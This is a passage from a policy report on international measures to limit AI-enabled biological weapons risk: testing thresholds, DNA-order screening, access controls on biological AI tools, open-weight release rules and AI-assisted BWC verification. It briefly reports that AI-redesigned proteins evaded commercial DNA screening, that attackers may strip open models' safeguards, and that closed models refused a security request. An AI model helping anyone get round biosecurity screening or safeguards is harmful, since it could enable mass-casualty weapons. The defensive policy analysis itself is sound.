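The EU has a common category of risk but no common threshold for when that risk becomes unacceptable. Each developer defines its own risk levels and argues that its model falls below the unacceptable one. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models and both comply.

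An exact threshold is difficult because the best test is so expensive. Suppose governments agreed that a model is dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of completing difficult laboratory work. In Hong's trial, 6.6% of people without AI completed the core tasks, so the threshold would be about 13.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, a trial would need roughly

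*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320

people in each group. That makes 640 in total, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, and the model might be obsolete by the time they finished. In practice a threshold would have to rest on written tests, which exaggerate what novices can do. Governments could pool money for an occasional large trial to find out by how much.

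Lewis also writes that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and left out its own. Any country would be tempted to do the same with AI. A limit based on computing power would affect the companies with the most chips, which are mainly American. A limit based on what a model can do would be fairer, but each side would then want to check the other's tests.

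An agreement among the United States, China and the EU would cover most leading models. They would have to share their test methods and some scores, but could keep the most sensitive questions secret. INHR/CNAS suggest using harmless substitute experiments and warn testers against confirming a danger in the laboratory if doing so would create something dangerous. They also want models tested together with robots and other software, because a model that is harmless by itself may be more capable with these tools.

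An outside institute with access to a company's model could catch the company hiding a dangerous result. Institutes would therefore do most of the work of running such a system, and the Network could write the common methods, though it had not published any for CBRN by December 2026. Bessent's plan to share testing methods with China might lead to common CBRN methods, and Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. But Chinese accounts of the dialogue's agenda do not mention testing.

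### Screening of synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA made to their own design from a company instead of extracting every gene they study from a living thing. These orders are a good place for a check because they are one of the points where someone with a dangerous design on a computer has to turn it into physical material.

A company that screens DNA orders compares each one with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real person at an institution with a plausible need for it. Software passes most orders. A specialist examines the rest, asks the customer for an explanation, and refuses or reports an order that still looks suspicious. The company keeps records so that investigators can trace a sequence. Makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory print its own DNA, can build similar checks into the equipment.

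Governments agree on the idea and differ over whether to require it.

| Government | Main rule or proposal | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 framework telling researchers with federal funds to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one | Only as a condition of funding |
| Britain | Guidance for companies and buyers, October 2024 | No |
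| EU | Screening duties in the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Only once the European Parliament and member governments adopt it |
| China | Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021: buyers must register listed biological materials and equipment, and individuals may not buy them | Yes, but the law does not set out how companies must screen DNA orders |

Companies that do not screen orders are the main weakness. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, have estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's capacity. Companies that do not screen save the cost of specialists and can deliver faster. A buyer refused by one company can also try another unless companies share information about refusals, which competition and privacy laws make them cautious about doing.

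Governments can put pressure on these companies without a treaty because they fund much of the world's biological research. If the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and China all refused to fund purchases from companies that do not screen orders, few large suppliers could afford to refuse screening. The approach would need perhaps a dozen governments, and they would have to share very little information with one another. Only the company and, for suspicious orders, its national authorities would need to see customers' designs, which are trade secrets. Auditors could identify companies that fail to screen by placing harmless orders that should be flagged.

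AI makes screening harder, because a newly designed sequence may not resemble anything on the list. Microsoft scientists and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past commercial screening programs. The developers updated the programs, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did the tests on computers and made none of the proteins. AI safety institutes could repeat such tests whenever biological design tools improve, and share the results privately with the companies.

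Researchers in poorer countries have reason to worry about customer checks. A new laboratory in Lagos is more likely to be unfamiliar to a supplier's staff than a famous one in Boston, and a refusal or a month's delay could ruin its project. Clear grounds for refusal, a quick appeal and local suppliers would all help. Local suppliers can already use free screening software from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, one of the bodies that endorsed the INHR/CNAS recommendations, which cover both orders and benchtop machines. Screening is the most developed of all the measures in practice, although it is still voluntary in most countries.

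### Controlled access to biological AI tools and data

Hardly any of the specialised AI tools that biologists use have safeguards. Most come from universities, which publish their tools as a normal part of research and rarely have security staff.

Controls could start before training, with the developer assessing whether the planned tool could give dangerous help and leaving out data that would mainly contribute to such help. The makers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from across the living world, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. If the finished tool still raised concerns, the developer could keep it on its own servers, check users' identities and reasons for using it, and record what they did. INHR/CNAS recommend such assessments for biological models and suggest considering limits on the release of models trained on large amounts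 of sensitive data. They confine these proposals to harms with a global impact, which should leave the great majority of tools unaffected.

Governments could apply the same approach to the data. Most genome sequences are already public, so restricting access to them now would achieve little. New experimental results that explain what makes a pathogen more dangerous are a better target, because a government or research funder can still decide who sees them.

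An agreement to restrict access to biological AI tools and sensitive data would need many more participants than a rule for chatbots. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but a university group may be able to build a useful biological model, so a tool restricted in one country could appear in another. Governments would have to agree on which data are sensitive, and a detailed list would itself be an information hazard. Users would have to disclose who they are and what they are working on, perhaps to a foreign competitor. Governments could detect a breach if a restricted tool or dataset turned up online, but by then nobody could recall the copies.

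Developing countries' objection is strongest against a list of approved users for biological AI, which would extend the dispute over transfer controls. Those controls were already contentious in the BWC talks of the 1990s, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes them as still one of the hardest subjects to settle. A list would look especially unfair to countries that share samples of new pathogens and could then be denied the best tools for studying them. An independent body that approved users by the same criteria everywhere would answer part of the complaint, though governments with the best tools might not let it decide.

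Governments struggle to agree on even mild shared language. In August the American delegation proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that INHR/CNAS cite as a useful precedent. China wanted at least to "acknowledge" them. Now that Biden's reporting threshold for biological models is gone, controls as of December 2026 depend mostly on individual developers, such as Anthropic, which restricts advanced biology questions. Institutes could at least tell universities which tools need protection, since few researchers can judge that themselves.

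### Rules for releasing open-weight models

UK AISI found that leading open models trail leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests roughly how long a closed model's safeguards protect the public. If the gap were the same in biology, an ability that first appeared in a safeguarded closed model in January would be available without those safeguards between May and August.

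Nobody has shown that open models lag behind closed ones by the same amount in biology as in programming. The lag in biology could be longer, because developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data more easily than programming, which every customer wants. But it could also be shorter, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers may pick up biological skills without special effort. An institute could measure the lag by giving the same biology tests to open and closed models every few months and publishing only the number of months between them.

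A release rule would have to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models on this assumption before publishing them in August 2025. It trained a version to do well in biology, to see what a skilled attacker could achieve, and found that this version still did not reach the company's "High" threshold. It also judged that this version added little compared with open models that people could already download. A common rule could require every developer to run the same tests, show the results to its national institute and wait for a reply. If the model failed, the developer could remove the dangerous ability, offer the model only through its own servers, or delay release while governments and health services prepared.

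Developers may be able to build models that lack dangerous biological knowledge. In August 2025, researchers from UK AISI, EleutherAI (a non-profit research group) and elsewhere reported training small models on text from which they had filtered out dangerous biology. The models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material and did no worse at other subjects. But they could still use such material when a user supplied it, a weakness that China's 2025 framework also describes.

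Supporters of open models have serious objections. Researchers can study an open model in ways that a company would not allow on a closed one, small firms can adapt it cheaply, and nobody can cut them off from it. In July, Hugging Face used an open model against an intruder after closed models refused to help. For many developing countries, an open model is also the only capable one they can run on their own computers and train in their own languages without an American company's permission. A rule limited to CBRN abilities would preserve nearly all of these benefits, but governments could extend it later, or a slow review could favour the large companies that sell closed models.

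The measure would need only the United States, China, France and any other country whose companies publish models near the frontier. They would have to disclose little, because the model will be public anyway. A breach would be easier to detect than a breach of the other measures, since any institute could download the model and test it, but it would be impossible to undo.

Limiting open models is much harder politically. Limits would affect China more, because so many of its companies' best models are open. The White House's 2025 action plan also encourages open models. INHR/CNAS only ask governments to consider when limits might be appropriate, though Chinese organisations' endorsement of even that is notable. The EU comes closest to having a rule, since its AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork but holds those that are powerful enough to its safety duties. No international rule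 existed in December 2026.

### AI-assisted verification of the BWC

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had ended the talks on inspections in 2001 and had avoided the subject since. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". The Nuclear Threat Initiative also welcomed it in a statement, which pointed to the group's own recommendation to use AI to find signs of illicit work in biological research and said it was preparing a pilot.

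Trump did not explain how the system would work. In a plausible version, governments would first agree on what data to supply, such as yearly declarations, scientific papers, trade records and reports of disease outbreaks. Software would compare these and flag inconsistencies. Analysts would examine the alerts, BWC members would ask the state concerned for an explanation, and inspectors would visit if the answer was unconvincing.

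AI helps with the comparison, but members have never agreed on the other steps. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that the convention has no standing arrangement for collecting, analysing and following up on data. Fluegel adds that no specialist expects AI to fill this gap alone, and that some now doubt that verification is possible at all.

False alarms would be a severe problem. Suppose the world has 50,000 relevant facilities and 10 of them are working on weapons. A system that flags 90% of those 10 and only 1% of the rest would raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged facilities would be working on weapons. These numbers are invented, but a real system would face the same difficulty as long as secret programmes are rare. Mistakes can have grave consequences. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after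 satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons.

The system would also need nearly universal membership and more disclosure than any other measure. Even then, it is unclear who could build one that Washington, Beijing and Moscow all trusted. Governments would suspect the builder of favouring its friends if the system's workings were secret, but making them public would let a state with a secret programme rehearse its declarations until the system raised no alarm. Institutes could measure how often the software was wrong and whether it treated papers in Chinese or Russian differently from papers in English.

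Little followed the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that Trump spent less than two of his 58 minutes on biological weapons and that the White House published no plan. When BWC members met in Geneva that December, the United States held a lunchtime event instead of submitting a working paper. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first of three discussion questions.

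Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke there about using AI to improve members' voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate attacks and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The speakers then sidestepped questions about how to make such a system reliable.

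The following March, DiNanno told senators that his staff were trying to make Trump's idea a reality "in the very near term" (DiNanno, 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). In the negotiations, American diplomats were more cautious. CBW Events reports that in February they wanted a future working group on verification to consider only the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations wanted a broader scope. In August the Americans raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". If they meant to oppose binding measures, their position would be hard to reconcile with DiNanno's view that arms control agreements must be verifiable and enforceable.

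By the end of August, members taking part in the talks had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report. It would set up a verification group and a scientific body, with a committee of up to 25 experts, that could report on AI every year. Staff from AI safety institutes would be good candidates for the committee. But Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and no part of the report is final until members agree on all of it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 review conference, warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding". The final session was due on 7–11 December. After the 2027 review conference, the next is not due until 2032.

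Fluegel thinks supporters should treat Trump's remark as a political opening and worry less about its technical merits. The United States could offer poorer countries American AI tools for medical research and for preparing their declarations. That would give Washington a new export and give developing countries some of the technology they were promised under the BWC. If the tools could not be switched off in a dispute, the offer might win votes for verification measures, though it would not verify anything itself.

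### How much agreement each measure needs

The table lists the measures by how many states each needs, starting with the fewest, and ranks them by how much disclosure they require, with 1 for the least. The numbers of states are rough estimates of how many would need to take part for a measure to be useful. The ranking does not account for cost. Rules for open-weight models would rank much worse on cost, especially for China.

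| Measure | States needed | What they must disclose | Disclosure rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | 2: the United States and China | That a failure happened, and in what kind of system | 4 |
| Common thresholds and tests | The United States, China and the EU | Testing methods and some scores | 5 |
| Rules for open-weight models | A handful with companies near the frontier | Test results for models that will be public anyway | 3 |
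| DNA screening | Perhaps a dozen large funders and producers | Almost nothing to other governments | 2 |
| Controlled biological tools and data | Several dozen with active research universities | Users' identities and purposes, and which data are sensitive | 6 |
| Declared ban | Nearly all BWC members, though a few could start | Nothing | 1 |
| AI-assisted verification | Nearly all BWC members | Detailed information about laboratories, research and trade | 7 |
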